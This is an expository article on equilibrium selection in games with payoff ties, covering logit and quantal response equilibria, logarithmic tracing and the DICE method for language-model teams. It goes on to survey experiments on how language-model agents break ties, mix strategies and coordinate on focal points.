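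Payoff ties can be assigned probability zero if all cells of the table vary independently, but often they cannot. For example, suppose two players with two actions each play a game twice. A policy consists of a first action and a reply to each of the four possible first rounds, so each player has 32 pure policies and the table has 1,024 cells. But only 16 sequences of play are possible, and if each player's payoff is the sum over both rounds, it takes at most 10 different values. Changing the payoffs of a single round does not remove these ties.

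A sequential game can have a continuum of equilibria even when its terminal payoffs are generic. Suppose a firm gets 0 for staying out of a market, 1 for entering if the incumbent shares it, and −1 for entering if the incumbent fights. If the firm stays out, the incumbent never carries out its plan, so any plan to fight with probability ½ or more keeps the firm out in equilibrium. Changing the payoffs slightly moves this threshold but doesn't remove the continuum. This is why the literature on stable sets treats generic sequential games separately.

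Rewards that record only success or failure also produce ties. If each of three actions independently earns 0 or 1 with equal probability against a given opponent action, at least two actions tie for best in five cases out of eight. These ties disappear if success is random and the actions have slightly different success rates.

Identical agents and resources can produce a loop of equilibria, as in the Kohlberg–Mertens game. Suppose three agents each choose one of two identical servers, and each wants as few agents as possible on its server. When two agents share a server, one that moved alone would still share with one other agent, so it would neither gain nor lose. All six ways to split the agents two to one are therefore equilibria, and so are the mixtures between neighbouring splits.

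Unlike the Kohlberg–Mertens loop, this loop has index 0, and learning rules that lower the game's potential can settle on it. In the only other equilibrium, which has index +1, all three agents toss fair coins. The effect of a small change on the loop depends on the change. If one server becomes cheaper by 0.01, the three splits with two agents on that server become strict equilibria. If instead agent 1 slightly prefers sharing with agent 3, agent 2 with agent 1, and agent 3 with agent 2, then exactly one agent gains by moving at every split. Best responses then cycle endlessly through the six splits, and the coin tosses are the only equilibrium left.

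## Smoothing responses to select an equilibrium

In the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, each player shows heads half the time, although any other mix would give them the same expected payoff. One way to explain this is to add a little noise to the payoffs. Noise gives each player a single response instead of a set, and enough noise leaves the game with a single equilibrium. Researchers therefore also use it to select equilibria, most recently for teams of language models.

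### Why an indifferent player would choose the right odds

In 1973 John Harsanyi proposed that players only seem to randomise, because each acts on small reasons that the other cannot see. In the version of Matching Pennies where player 1 gets 2 instead of 1 for two Heads, player 1 shows Head with probability *p* = 0.5 in equilibrium, and player 2 with probability *q* = 0.4. Now suppose each player also gets a private bonus for showing Head, drawn independently and uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1.

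1. Apart from the bonus, Head earns player 1 5*q* − 2 more than Tail. Player 1 shows Head if its bonus is above 2 − 5*q*, which has probability *p* = ½ + 5(5*q* − 2).
2. Head earns player 2 2 − 4*p* more than Tail, so in the same way *q* = ½ + 5(2 − 4*p*).
3. The solution is *p* ≈ 0.505 and *q* ≈ 0.4002.

A player strictly prefers one side unless its bonus is exactly at the cutoff. The players therefore don't randomize, but they still can't predict each other's choices. Their incentives now keep the probabilities where they are. If *q* rose to 0.41, for example, player 1 would show Head 75% of the time, and player 2 would then do better to show Tail whatever its bonus.

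As the range of bonuses shrinks to zero, *p* and *q* approach 0.5 and 0.4. Harsanyi's purification theorem establishes that in generic games every equilibrium is a limit of this kind. The theorem does not cover equilibria like (Down, Right) in Nash's example of instability, where Up is never worse than Down, so a player with any positive bonus for Up abandons the equilibrium. *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Bhaskar and Stinchcombe, 2024) extends the idea to sequential games by adding private shocks to the payoffs at every possible ending, and uses it to determine what a player should infer after a move that the equilibrium rules out.

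Another answer is that the odds describe beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the competing interpretations of mixed strategies, and a 1995 theorem by Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger supports it. If two players know each other's payoffs, know that both are rational, and know what each believes about the other's action, their beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, player 1 may show Head, and the probability of ½ is player 2's belief about player 1's action. With three or more players, the theorem needs stronger assumptions, including a shared prior. Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, it doesn't predict how often an indifferent player will actually show Head.

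### The logit response

If action *a* has expected payoff *u*(*a*), the **logit response** assigns it probability proportional to exp(*u*(*a*)/τ), where the temperature τ is a positive number. For three actions with expected payoffs 3, 3 and 1, the probabilities are about 47%, 47% and 6% at τ = 1. At τ = 0.25, the third action's probability is about 0.02%. The exact best responses are the mixtures of the first two actions, and the logit response approaches the 50–50 mixture as τ falls toward 0.

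This response maximises expected payoff plus a bonus for randomness, equal to τ times the policy's entropy. The entropy is −Σ *c*(*a*) ln *c*(*a*), where *c*(*a*) is the probability that the policy plays action *a*.

1. Entropy rises infinitely steeply as a probability leaves zero, so the agent uses every action at least a little.
2. At the maximum, shifting a little probability between two actions must not change the total. So *u*(*a*) − τ ln *c*(*a*) must be the same number *K* for every action.
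3. Therefore *c*(*a*) = exp((*u*(*a*) − *K*)/τ), where *K* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Since entropy is strictly concave, the response set always contains exactly one maximiser, which varies continuously with the other players' policies. Brouwer's theorem is then enough to prove that some profile of policies is a logit response to itself, without Kakutani's generalisation.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, call such a fixed point a **quantal response equilibrium**. Each player responds noisily to the others' actual behaviour, which is equally noisy. The definition also allows other kinds of noise. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (Gui and Taşkesen, 2026) explains that the logit version arises if every action's payoff gets an independent shock and the player picks the action with the highest total. The shocks come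 from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. If each player privately sees only its own shocks, this is Harsanyi's model with a particular kind of noise. But noise removes ties only if it differs between actions. If two tied actions always get the same shock, they stay tied, so Gui and Taşkesen define responses to noisy payoffs as a correspondence in general.

### What uniqueness costs

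In Ann and Bob's coordination game, both get 1 at (up, left) and at (down, right), and 0 otherwise. Let Ann play up with probability *p* and Bob left with probability *q*. Up earns Ann *q* and down earns her 1 − *q*. With *x* = 2*p* − 1 and *y* = 2*q* − 1, the logit responses become

*x* = tanh(*y*/2τ) and *y* = tanh(*x*/2τ).

The slope of tanh is 1 at zero and smaller everywhere else, so tanh(*z*) is closer to zero than *z* is for any nonzero *z*. If τ is at least ½, then unless *x* and *y* are both zero, *x* would have to be closer to zero than *y* and *y* closer than *x*, which is impossible. The even mix is therefore the only equilibrium. If τ is below ½, there are two more.

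| Temperature | Equilibrium values of *p* and *q* | Probability of matching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.145, 0.5 or 0.855 | 0.75, 0.5 or 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.021, 0.5 or 0.979 | 0.96, 0.5 or 0.96 |

**Ann and Bob therefore earn only half of what they could when the equilibrium is unique.** The entropy bonus does not always make up for this. At τ = 0.6, each gets about 0.92 including the bonus, but would get 1 without any bonus if they always matched.

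The threshold depends on the kind of noise. Gui and Taşkesen study players who know how the shock to each action is distributed but not how the shocks depend on one another, and who assume the most favourable possibility. With uniformly distributed shocks, these players drop poor actions entirely. In Ann and Bob's game, the even mix is then the only equilibrium if the range of the shocks is wider than 1, but if it is narrower, there are also equilibria in which Ann and Bob always match.

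### Lowering the temperature

One can try to get a unique prediction with less noise by starting at a high temperature and following the equilibrium as the temperature falls. At infinite temperature, every agent plays each of its actions with equal probability. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the noise vanishes, and that in generic games this procedure selects exactly one of them.

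*DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on teams of language models, analyses a version of the coordination game in which matching on one action gives each player 1 and matching on the other gives 0.7. At temperature τ = 1, each player chooses the better action with probability 0.56. This rises to 0.77 at τ = 0.5 and 0.96 at τ = 0.3, and approaches 1 as τ falls to zero. Two other equilibria appear when τ drops below about 0.26, but they are not connected to this path. At τ = 0.27, the equilibrium is still unique and gives each player an expected payoff of 0.94. Keeping the equilibrium unique lowers payoffs only slightly here because one convention is better for both players, but it lowers them much more when the conventions are equally good.

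In the original game, where both ways of matching give a payoff of 1, lowering the temperature does not help the players coordinate. The path stays at the even mix as the temperature falls and ends at the mixed equilibrium, where the players match half the time. This is consistent with the selection theorem, which covers only generic games, because a game with such exact symmetry is not generic.

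The path can also lead to the worse of two equilibria. In a stag hunt, hare always yields 3, while stag yields 4 if both players hunt it and 0 otherwise. Against an even mix, stag yields 2 on average, less than hare's 3, so the probability of stag starts below ½. It can't cross ½, because hare is strictly better at that point. The path ends with both players hunting hare, although both would do better if they both hunted stag. In symmetric two-action games like this one, the path leads to the equilibrium where both players choose the better reply to an even mix, called the **risk-dominant** equilibrium.

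A game can have several Nash equilibria that are limits of logit equilibria. *Congestion, equilibrium and learning* (2007) shows this in the minority game, where three players each choose one of two sides and want to be in the minority. The limits include equilibria in which two players share a side, and others in which two players take opposite sides while the third tosses a fair coin. To select one equilibrium, we therefore also have to specify which path of logit equilibria to follow.

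Learners may be unable to follow the path even when it leads to a sensible equilibrium. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) gives a game with four actions, where three resemble rock-paper-scissors and the only pure equilibrium is on the fourth. Logit learning is stable close to that equilibrium at low temperatures. At intermediate temperatures it can be unstable, because players use one of the other actions often enough to draw opponents away from the fourth. Agents that become more precise as they learn have to pass through these intermediate temperatures before they reach the low ones where learning is stable.

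### Trembles and logarithmic tracing

In 1975 Reinhard Selten proposed a test based on small mistakes. An equilibrium is **trembling-hand perfect** if each player's policy is still a best response when everyone sometimes plays every other action by mistake, for at least one sequence of such mistakes whose probabilities shrink to zero. In Nash's example, (Down, Right) fails this test, while both of Ann and Bob's pure equilibria pass because they are strict. The test removes some equilibria that depend on ties in payoffs, but it does not choose among strict ones.

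Limits of logit equilibria can fail Selten's test of trembling-hand perfection. Suppose player 2 gets 1 for Left and 0 for Right, and player 1 gets 1 in every case except (Down, Right), which gives 0. Any chance that player 2 plays Right by mistake makes Up strictly better than Down, so only Up is trembling-hand perfect. At temperature τ = 0.1, however, player 2 plays Right about once in 22,000 times, and player 1 chooses Up only 50.01% of the time. As τ goes to 0, Up's advantage shrinks faster than τ, so player 1's strategy converges to an even mix of Up and Down.

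**Tracing** methods, which Harsanyi also pioneered, follow a path of equilibria from a simplified game to the real one. *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (Dong and Zhang, November 2026) uses a path like the logit one but replaces entropy with the sum of the log probabilities. Its result covers games in which every player gets a positive payoff if all choose the same action and nothing otherwise. The payoffs can differ between players and actions.

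Each player maximises λ times its payoff plus the sum of the logarithms of its action probabilities. At λ = 0, every player mixes evenly, and payoffs matter more as λ grows. With *m* actions, no player can gain more than (*m* − 1)/λ by deviating, so the path traced as λ grows can end only at Nash equilibria. With two players, it ends at the action with the highest sum of the square roots of the payoffs, provided there is only one such action.

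The proof assigns each action *j* a number *U*ⱼ, which is λ times the probability that everyone chooses *j*.

1. In equilibrium, a function *f*ⱼ(*U*ⱼ) has the same value for every action. This function is *t* divided by the product of (1 + *a*ᵢⱼ*t*) over all players *i*, where *t* stands for *U*ⱼ and *a*ᵢⱼ is player *i*'s payoff if everyone chooses *j*.
2. Each function rises from zero to a single peak and then falls back towards zero. On the path from the even mix, all actions start on the rising side.
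3. The action with the lowest peak reaches it first. The common value then has to fall, so the other actions slide back down the rising side while this one continues down the far side.
4. Its *U*ⱼ grows without limit while the others shrink to zero, so everyone ends up choosing it.

The square-root rule fails with three players. If action A gives them 16, 1 and 1 and action B gives each 4.41, the square roots sum to 6 for A and 6.3 for B, but the path leads to A because A's peak is slightly lower, at 0.03340 compared with 0.03359 for B.

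### DICE: logit equilibrium for teams of language models

Xie and colleagues start from the finding that teams of language models often do no better than one strong model that makes several attempts and keeps the best. They argue that a core reason is the lack of a rule for selecting an equilibrium. One agent may divide the task into parts while another expects a debate. Either convention could work if every agent followed it, but mixing them does not. They prove that if learning keeps returning to the worse of two equilibria with at least some fixed probability, the total loss grows in proportion to time. The proof assumes that selection fails and does not show that this happens in real teams.

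One solution is the heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium (HQRE), a logit equilibrium in which the temperature can differ between agents and situations. The model of the team is a Markov game in which agents share a public record and also have private information.

Xie and colleagues' monotonicity condition guarantees a unique HQRE if the lowest temperature is above a constant *L*, which measures how strongly a joint change in the agents' policies can reinforce itself. In Ann and Bob's original game, *L* = ½, so the condition gives exactly the threshold found above. In the game with payoffs of 1 and 0.7, it requires a temperature above 0.425, although 0.26 is enough. Xie and colleagues' description of games with *L* = 0 as fully cooperative doesn't fit their definition. Matching Pennies has *L* = 0 because one player loses whatever the other gains from a joint change, while *L* is positive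 in Ann and Bob's game, where the players' interests coincide.

Under further smoothness conditions, they prove that a suitable learning method approaches the HQRE at a steady rate and that its total loss stays bounded. But they measure this loss against the HQRE, not the best equilibrium, so at τ = 0.6 Ann and Bob could meet this guarantee and still fail to match half the time.

Both of their algorithms use a coordinator and usually three executors. The coordinator sends a message of up to 70 tokens, each executor produces an answer, and the coordinator then combines the answers.

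- **DICE-PC** leaves the language models unchanged. For each executor, it learns the value of different settings, such as how randomly the model picks words and whether it may use tools, and chooses among them by logit response.
- **DICE-FT** trains small add-on modules for the executors, with an entropy bonus that is larger where a frozen reference model is less certain of the next word. It rejects updates that move an executor too far from its original behaviour.

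Xie and colleagues tested these methods on eleven benchmarks that cover reasoning, planning, information gathering and cooperative games. Across six reasoning and planning benchmarks, DICE-PC scored 4.3 percentage points higher on average than the best baseline of its kind, and DICE-FT scored 8.5 points higher. The baselines in both averages used 4-billion-parameter models. A single 14-billion-parameter model that answered each question 64 times and took the most common answer was stronger on all five reasoning tests. Including it reduces DICE-PC's lead to 2.5 points.

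The difference was larger in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. A team of 32-billion-parameter models scored 22.8 with DICE-FT and 17.3 with conventional fine-tuning.

### Do the experiments isolate selection?

DICE-PC normally makes eight attempts at a problem and keeps the best result, which would help any method. Xie and colleagues therefore also report averages for a single attempt.

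| Method | One attempt | Eight attempts, best kept |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 76.4 | — |
| Three agents with fixed settings | 78.5 | 79.4 |
| DICE-PC | 79.8 | 81.2 |

Going from one model to three agents with fixed settings adds 2.1 points, learning the settings adds 1.3, and making eight attempts adds 1.4. Even the 1.3 points may not come from equilibrium selection, because learning good settings for each problem could also help an agent working alone. Xie and colleagues also do not measure how many equilibria these tasks have.

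Another DICE experiment removed only the entropy bonus. Accuracy on AIME24, a mathematics test, fell from 86.3% to 80.9%, which is lower than the 84.0% scored by the team whose settings were fixed rather than learned. This shows that regularisation matters for DICE, but entropy also helps agents explore and makes training more stable, so the drop could have other causes. A better test would fix a convention by some other means, such as an explicit protocol, and see whether the advantage disappears.

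Xie and colleagues set out to check the uniqueness condition directly in only one setting, a text version of Hanabi. Removing regularisation lowered the score from 18.7 to 14.3. They estimate that the lowest temperature exceeded *L* by about 0.074 after training. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's default lowest temperature of 0.01. *L* cannot be negative, because changing one agent's policy in a single situation does not alter its own incentives there, so the margin should be at most 0.01. Multiplying all temperatures by four increased the estimated margin but lowered the score to 15.4, which is consistent with Ann and Bob's game, where achieving uniqueness also reduced performance.

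Estimating *L* for the larger tasks would require calculating how each agent's gradients depend on the other agents' policies, through entire language models. Xie and colleagues instead track how far the policies drift during training, and they acknowledge that small drift does not prove uniqueness. Their experiments mostly use models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and they leave open whether the condition holds at frontier scale. They report that on planning tasks with many constraints, the agents typically failed by following consistent but poor conventions, which a guarantee of uniqueness would not prevent.

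### Does the smoothing decide the outcome in advance?

One objection to all these methods is that they merely hide the choice of equilibrium in the regulariser, the term added to the payoff. We can test this by holding the payoffs fixed and changing one part of the method at a time.

| What changes | Game | Outcome before | Outcome after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: from an even mix to 80% stag | Stag hunt | Hare | Stag |
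| Number of labels for the worse action: from one to two | Matching pays 1 or 0.7 | Matching on the better action | Matching on the worse action |
| Regulariser: from entropy to logarithms | A pays Ann 100 and Bob 1; B pays each 32 | A | B |

In the first row, the bonus rewards closeness to a reference policy rather than to an even mix. An action's probability is then proportional to its reference probability times exp(*u*(*a*)/τ). Any reference policy that hunts stag more than 75% of the time leads to stag. For language models, a natural reference policy is their behaviour before further training, and DICE-FT keeps agents close to it. The conventions its agents reach may therefore depend on that behaviour as well as on the payoffs.

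In the second row, the worse action is listed twice under different names. An even mix over the list now puts two thirds of the probability on that action, which makes it the better reply. Gui and Taşkesen note that Gérard Debreu raised the problem of duplicates in 1960. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) describes a related effect in a coordination game that pays $1.80 or $0.90, where the number of outside options changes the logit prediction. The paper counts this in favour of logit equilibrium, which, unlike Nash equilibrium, correctly predicts such an effect in people. For designed agents, the effect is a drawback because the outcome can depend on how someone wrote the list of actions.

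In the third row, the square-root sums are 11 for A and 11.3 for B, so logarithmic tracing selects B. Under the logit response, Ann commits first because she has more at stake. At temperature τ = 10, she chooses A 97% of the time while Bob still mixes almost evenly. As the temperature falls further, Bob moves to A too.

The objection is therefore correct for these games, but it is weaker when one outcome is clearly better. Dong and Zhang show that in their class of games, tracing and a broad class of noisy responses always select an outcome that is best for everyone, if one exists. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) finds similar agreement in large populations that play symmetric two-action games. If one equilibrium has higher payoffs and also protects better against a mismatch, learning selects it under two noise models,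 whatever the agents' attitude to risk. But the second row shows that even a convention that is better for everyone may not be selected if the list of actions changes.

The freedom to choose the noise also makes it harder to explain behaviour. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that for any behaviour in any finite game, some noise distribution fits it, as long as every action has positive probability. Suppose action A pays 1 less than action B but a player chooses it 90% of the time. Noise can explain this if A's shock is 2 higher than B's 90% of the time and 18 lower otherwise. The difference averages zero, and each action's shock can still be uniformly distributed between −10 and 10. A good fit is therefore informative only if the researcher restricts the noise in advance, for example by requiring independent and identically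 distributed shocks.

A designer has to specify how the agents select an equilibrium, and can do so with a shared regulariser or a shared reflective oracle. The regulariser has the advantage that one short rule covers many games. But it can't select between Ann and Bob's two equally good conventions, because these differ only in the names of the actions. To match reliably, Ann and Bob need something beyond the payoffs, such as a common order of the actions or a choice that both find obvious.

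## How language-model agents choose among tied options

When several actions are tied for the best payoff, their names or their order in the prompt can determine which one a language model chooses. Whether this helps depends on whether the other agents see the same names and order, and on whether the game rewards agents for choosing the same action.

### Copies of one model in one-shot games

The largest test so far is *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a McGill University study that ran about 53,000 games between copies of the same model. It tested 13 models: Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and 11 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In the two-player games, each copy saw the payoff table, was told that the other player was the same model, and was instructed to maximise its own reward. Each game lasted one round, and the copies couldn't communicate.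 Each copy gave a probability for every action, and the researchers used these probabilities to compute the expected total payoff. The games had 2 to 10 actions, and each model played each game 12 to 30 times.

A score of 0 means the copies did as well as in the game's worst symmetric equilibrium. The best cell of the payoff table scores +1 and the worst −1, with proportional scores in between. Suppose both players get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The worst symmetric equilibrium is for both to flip fair coins, which gives an expected total of 1. The best total is 2 and the worst is 0. If both copies put 80% on the same action, their expected total is 1.36 and their score is 0.36. If the game instead rewards choosing different actions, the same policies give an expected total of 0.64 and a score of −0.36.

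Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored 0.7 to 0.9 in stag hunts and public goods games, where the best outcome requires both copies to choose the same action. In anti-coordination games, which reward choosing different actions, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5. In the two-action example, this would mean that both copies put more than 85% probability on the same action. The two hosted models did much better, and Gemini reached 1.00 in five of the seven types of game. Among the open-weight models, size did not predict performance.

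Sinishaw and colleagues rotated the action labels so that a preference for the first option would not look like coordination. But if both copies see the same rotated table, they will still match by always picking the first option. The researchers also used non-round payoffs to avoid accidental ties, so the benchmark tests how models choose among several equilibria more than what they do when exactly indifferent.

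### Why copies match easily but struggle to differ

Two agents that draw independently from the same probabilities over *K* options pick the same option with probability equal to the sum of the squared probabilities. This sum is at least 1/*K*, so **the agents differ with probability at most 1 − 1/*K***. They can always match by putting all the probability on one option. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Theory of Scene*, along with a version for more agents. The limit on differing holds for every model, prompt and temperature. With two actions, the limit is ½, which fair coins achieve, so copies that share a distribution can't average above 0 in the simple game that rewards differing.

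GPT-5.6 Luna nevertheless scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination games, so its copies must have used some difference between them, most likely the player number. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the agents had no player index to break the tie, but their protocol queries the copies as Players 1 and 2. The copies would always choose different actions if each took the action that corresponds to its number.

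Without such a difference, agents need randomness. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) notes that without it, identical agents provably can't get the best payoff in such games. The randomness also has to be private. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) points out that a shared random number leaves all copies in the same position, and that private draws may still collide.

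Yuan and colleagues tested pairs of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B agents on a task in which the two agents have ten steps to take eight targets. In the competitive version, an agent takes a target only if the other selects a different one. In the cooperative version, both must select the same target to take it. The table shows the share of 150 episodes in which the agents took all eight.

| Prompt | Competitive | Cooperative |
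|---|---|---|
| Reason about the scene | 40.7% | 96.7% |
| Predict the other agent and respond | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% |

Predicting what a copy will do is of limited use, because the copy is making the same prediction. In a smaller experiment, such predictions were right more than 90% of the time in the cooperative version but only about 30% of the time in the competitive one. Labeling one agent Leader and the other Follower did not help on its own. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, led the agents to choose differently on some steps but made them fail more often when they had to choose the same option.

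The Theory of Scene prompt tells each agent to work out whether the targets must be shared or divided, put them in a standard order, and take the part that its role indicates. The prompt's success shows that copies of an agent can follow a common tie-breaking rule when given one, but it doesn't show that they would find one themselves.

The McGill results were weaker for teams. Two teams of two or three interchangeable agents played each game, and only the open-weight models took part because of cost. With two actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B scored highest in coordination games, at 0.13 each, and most other models scored below 0. With three actions, nearly all scores were below 0, and Gemma 4's coordination score fell to −0.12.

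One likely reason is that an agent now has to guess how several others will divide. A team of three can split in 4 ways over two actions and in 10 ways over three actions. Some team games also reward teammates for choosing different actions. In "best shot", for example, one agent's effort can benefit everyone, so it is wasteful for all of them to make the effort. The comparison with two-player games is rough, because the two strongest models are missing and each team game was played only 8 or 9 times.

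### Exact ties and the order of the list

Foster (2026) tested indifference more directly in *Do Language Models Mix?*, using a version of Matching Pennies. The row player gets 2 for a match and 1 otherwise, and the column player gets 2 for a mismatch and 1 otherwise. In equilibrium both players mix evenly, so each player's two actions have the same expected payoff. Six models reasoned before answering, in a fresh conversation each time. Foster varied the letters that named the actions, their order and the size of the prizes.

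As row player, Gemma 4 31B chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in 1,438 and Qwen3.8 27B in 1,432. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each did so in 348 to 355 of 360 replies. For these models, the order of the list worked as a fixed tie-breaking rule. Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts, so each model appeared to mix evenly when its choices were averaged over all of them. An opponent who knew the order could get a payoff of 2 almost every time instead of the equilibrium average of 1.5.

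When the open-weight models answered without reasoning, the letters used to label the actions also affected their choices. Qwen chose an action 29 percentage points less often when it was labelled J than when it was labelled F, and Nemotron chose an action 48 points more often when it was labelled Z than when it was labelled W. Higher temperatures made the answers to each prompt more varied and pushed them towards even odds. This matches equilibrium play for the row player, but not for a column player whose equilibrium odds are uneven.

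Foster then raised the row player's prize for matching on the action "Top" from 2 to 8. In the new equilibrium, the column player chooses the action that matches Top only one time in eight, so the row player's two actions still tie, at 1.875 each, and the row player still mixes evenly. But each of the six models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, and people had chosen it 96% of the time in the experiment that Foster adapted. Top is the best response to an opponent who mixes evenly, because it then earns 4.5 and the other action earns 1.5. An opponent who expects Top can again get 2, rather than the 1.5 it would get if the row player mixed evenly.

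### Can models mix when asked to?

Models might fail to mix because they choose the wrong probabilities or because they can't carry out the right ones. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) isolated the second problem by asking eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, in 100 separate calls per probability. The models almost never answered "1" when the requested probability was 49%, but almost always did when it was just above 50%. Raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to the maximum made essentially no difference.

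When Yang and Zhang requested each of two words exactly 50% of the time, Gemini preferred "sun" to "moon" and "human" to "alien", with a mild bias towards whichever word came first. These preferences mattered only at the tie. When the researchers requested the favoured word 49% of the time and listed it first, Gemini never chose it.

Foster found the same with newer models. When the requested odds were uneven, the three frontier models chose the less likely letter in only 6 of 2,880 replies. Reasoning raised Qwen's average error from 9 to 18 percentage points.

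Showing a model its earlier choices brought the averages closer to even odds but made the sequence predictable. When asked to choose between two letters with even odds ten times in a row, Gemma chose each letter exactly five times in every one of the 48 sequences. Ten flips of a fair coin would split evenly only about a quarter of the time.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that models which collapse to one answer when sampling can still describe the whole distribution accurately in a single reply. Instruction-tuned models sampled worse than their base models, and the gap widened with each stage of tuning. The McGill scores rely on probabilities that the models state, and the same models might not play those mixtures if they had to act.

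Language models come much closer to requested odds when they can use an external source of random numbers. When Foster let the models request a random number between 0 and 1, their average error fell from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0, about what exact sampling would produce.

In the game, however, a model also has to decide to use the tool. Gemma used it in 98% of decisions with the original prize but in only 7% with the higher prizes. Even with the tool, four of the six models played in ways that would let an informed opponent earn 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium. Foster found no reliable gain against the other two, Haiku and Luna.

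### Focal points and invented conventions

People often coordinate on a **focal point**, an option that stands out for reasons other than its payoff. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They asked each question 90 times, with the answers in three orders. They measured coordination as the probability that two respondents choose the same answer, multiplied by the number of answers, so random choice gives about 1.

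When told simply to pick an answer, models agreed with one another more than people did. Their lead narrowed when the instruction was to coordinate, and on the Nottingham questions people did clearly better. People relied more on cultural cues, while the models often chose options that were central in some way. When asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models did as well as people or better. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then picked the first answer on a shuffled list, which works only if the other agent sees the list in the same order.

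Aharon and colleagues also tested models in a bargaining game where two players independently decide which of them should get each of several disks. Both incur a penalty if they disagree about a disk, so every complete agreement is an equilibrium. In simulated games against recorded human choices, GPT-oss-120B contested fewer disks than GPT-oss-20B. Replacing the smaller model with the larger one raised the human side's average payoff from 18.8 to 32.0, while the model's own payoff stayed at about 28.5.

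One model may default to a convention that another rejects. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the team 10 and a wrong one loses it 10. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off, which doesn't affect the payoff, or let Bob see the animal, which lowers the payoff by 5. If the players haven't agreed on a code and each picks one at random, their codes match half the time. The light then earns 0 on average, so it is better to show Bob the animal and earn a certain 5.

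Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat, while GPT-5.2 wrote in one game that the natural meaning of "on" was dog. Teams of different models scored well below 5. Some models turned the light on regardless of the animal, which gives Bob no information. Renaming the signals as red and blue lights or translating the game into German changed what models did, although the payoffs were the same. Alphabetical order is not a safe convention, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German.

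Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made coordination worse. Without that instruction, GPT-5.2 paid to reveal the animal about 75% of the time, in 100 trials per situation. With it, GPT-5.2 paid about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on regardless, as if the copies shared a code, which they did not.

Labels can even outweigh a small difference in payoff. In another game, models wrote programs to choose a lever and could coordinate either on one that paid 1.01 or on one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff.

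Hayler and colleagues also wrote a short instruction that tells agents to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. With this instruction, all the models they tested in the cat-and-dog game chose the sure 5. It also reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2. But it can make agents too cautious. When Yuan and colleagues tried it in their cooperative task, where agents have to settle on one of several equivalent targets, agents succeeded 66.7% of the time, compared with 96.7% with plain reasoning.

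### Repeated choices and unreliable messages

Agents that meet repeatedly could use past rounds to coordinate who chooses which option. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested this in 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents that each decide whether to use a limited resource. With four agents and room for two, an agent wins a point if it uses the resource and at most two agents do, or if it doesn't use the resource and more than two agents do. Otherwise it loses a point.

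This game has exact ties. If two agents go, each of the other two loses a point by staying out. Each would also lose a point by going, because a third agent would overload the resource, so both are indifferent.

Larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent goes with probability 0.65 and overloads occur 57% of the time, so only the larger models did worse than equilibrium. Agents tossing fair coins would overload the resource in 31.25% of rounds, but coin-tossing is not an equilibrium, because an agent facing three coin-tossers does better by going.

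The difference between larger and smaller models may have other causes, since personality instructions and the method of randomising also varied. In groups of three with room for one, overload ranged from 25% for agents told to be cautious to 89% for those told to be optimistic. In some runs, a program had a 15% chance of flipping each final decision, which kept decisions more varied than sampling temperature alone did.

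Agents can use messages to settle which equilibrium to play, but only if the messages are reliable. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026), agents took turns announcing whether they would hunt stag or hare. Stag yielded 4 if enough agents chose it and 0 otherwise, while hare always yielded 2. A simulator secretly reversed some agents' choices, both in the public record and in the game.

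Groups of five agents, which needed three stag hunters to succeed, did so in 97% of rounds when the simulator reversed one agent's choices and in 12% when it reversed four agents' choices. With four agents reversed, the original choices would still have succeeded in 78% of rounds. Most of the drop therefore came from the reversals themselves, since if all five agents choose stag and the simulator reverses four, only one stag hunter is left. The agents also chose stag less often as more reports were false. The experiment covered seven models but had no five-agent groups without reversals for comparison.

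### Do the models compute best responses?

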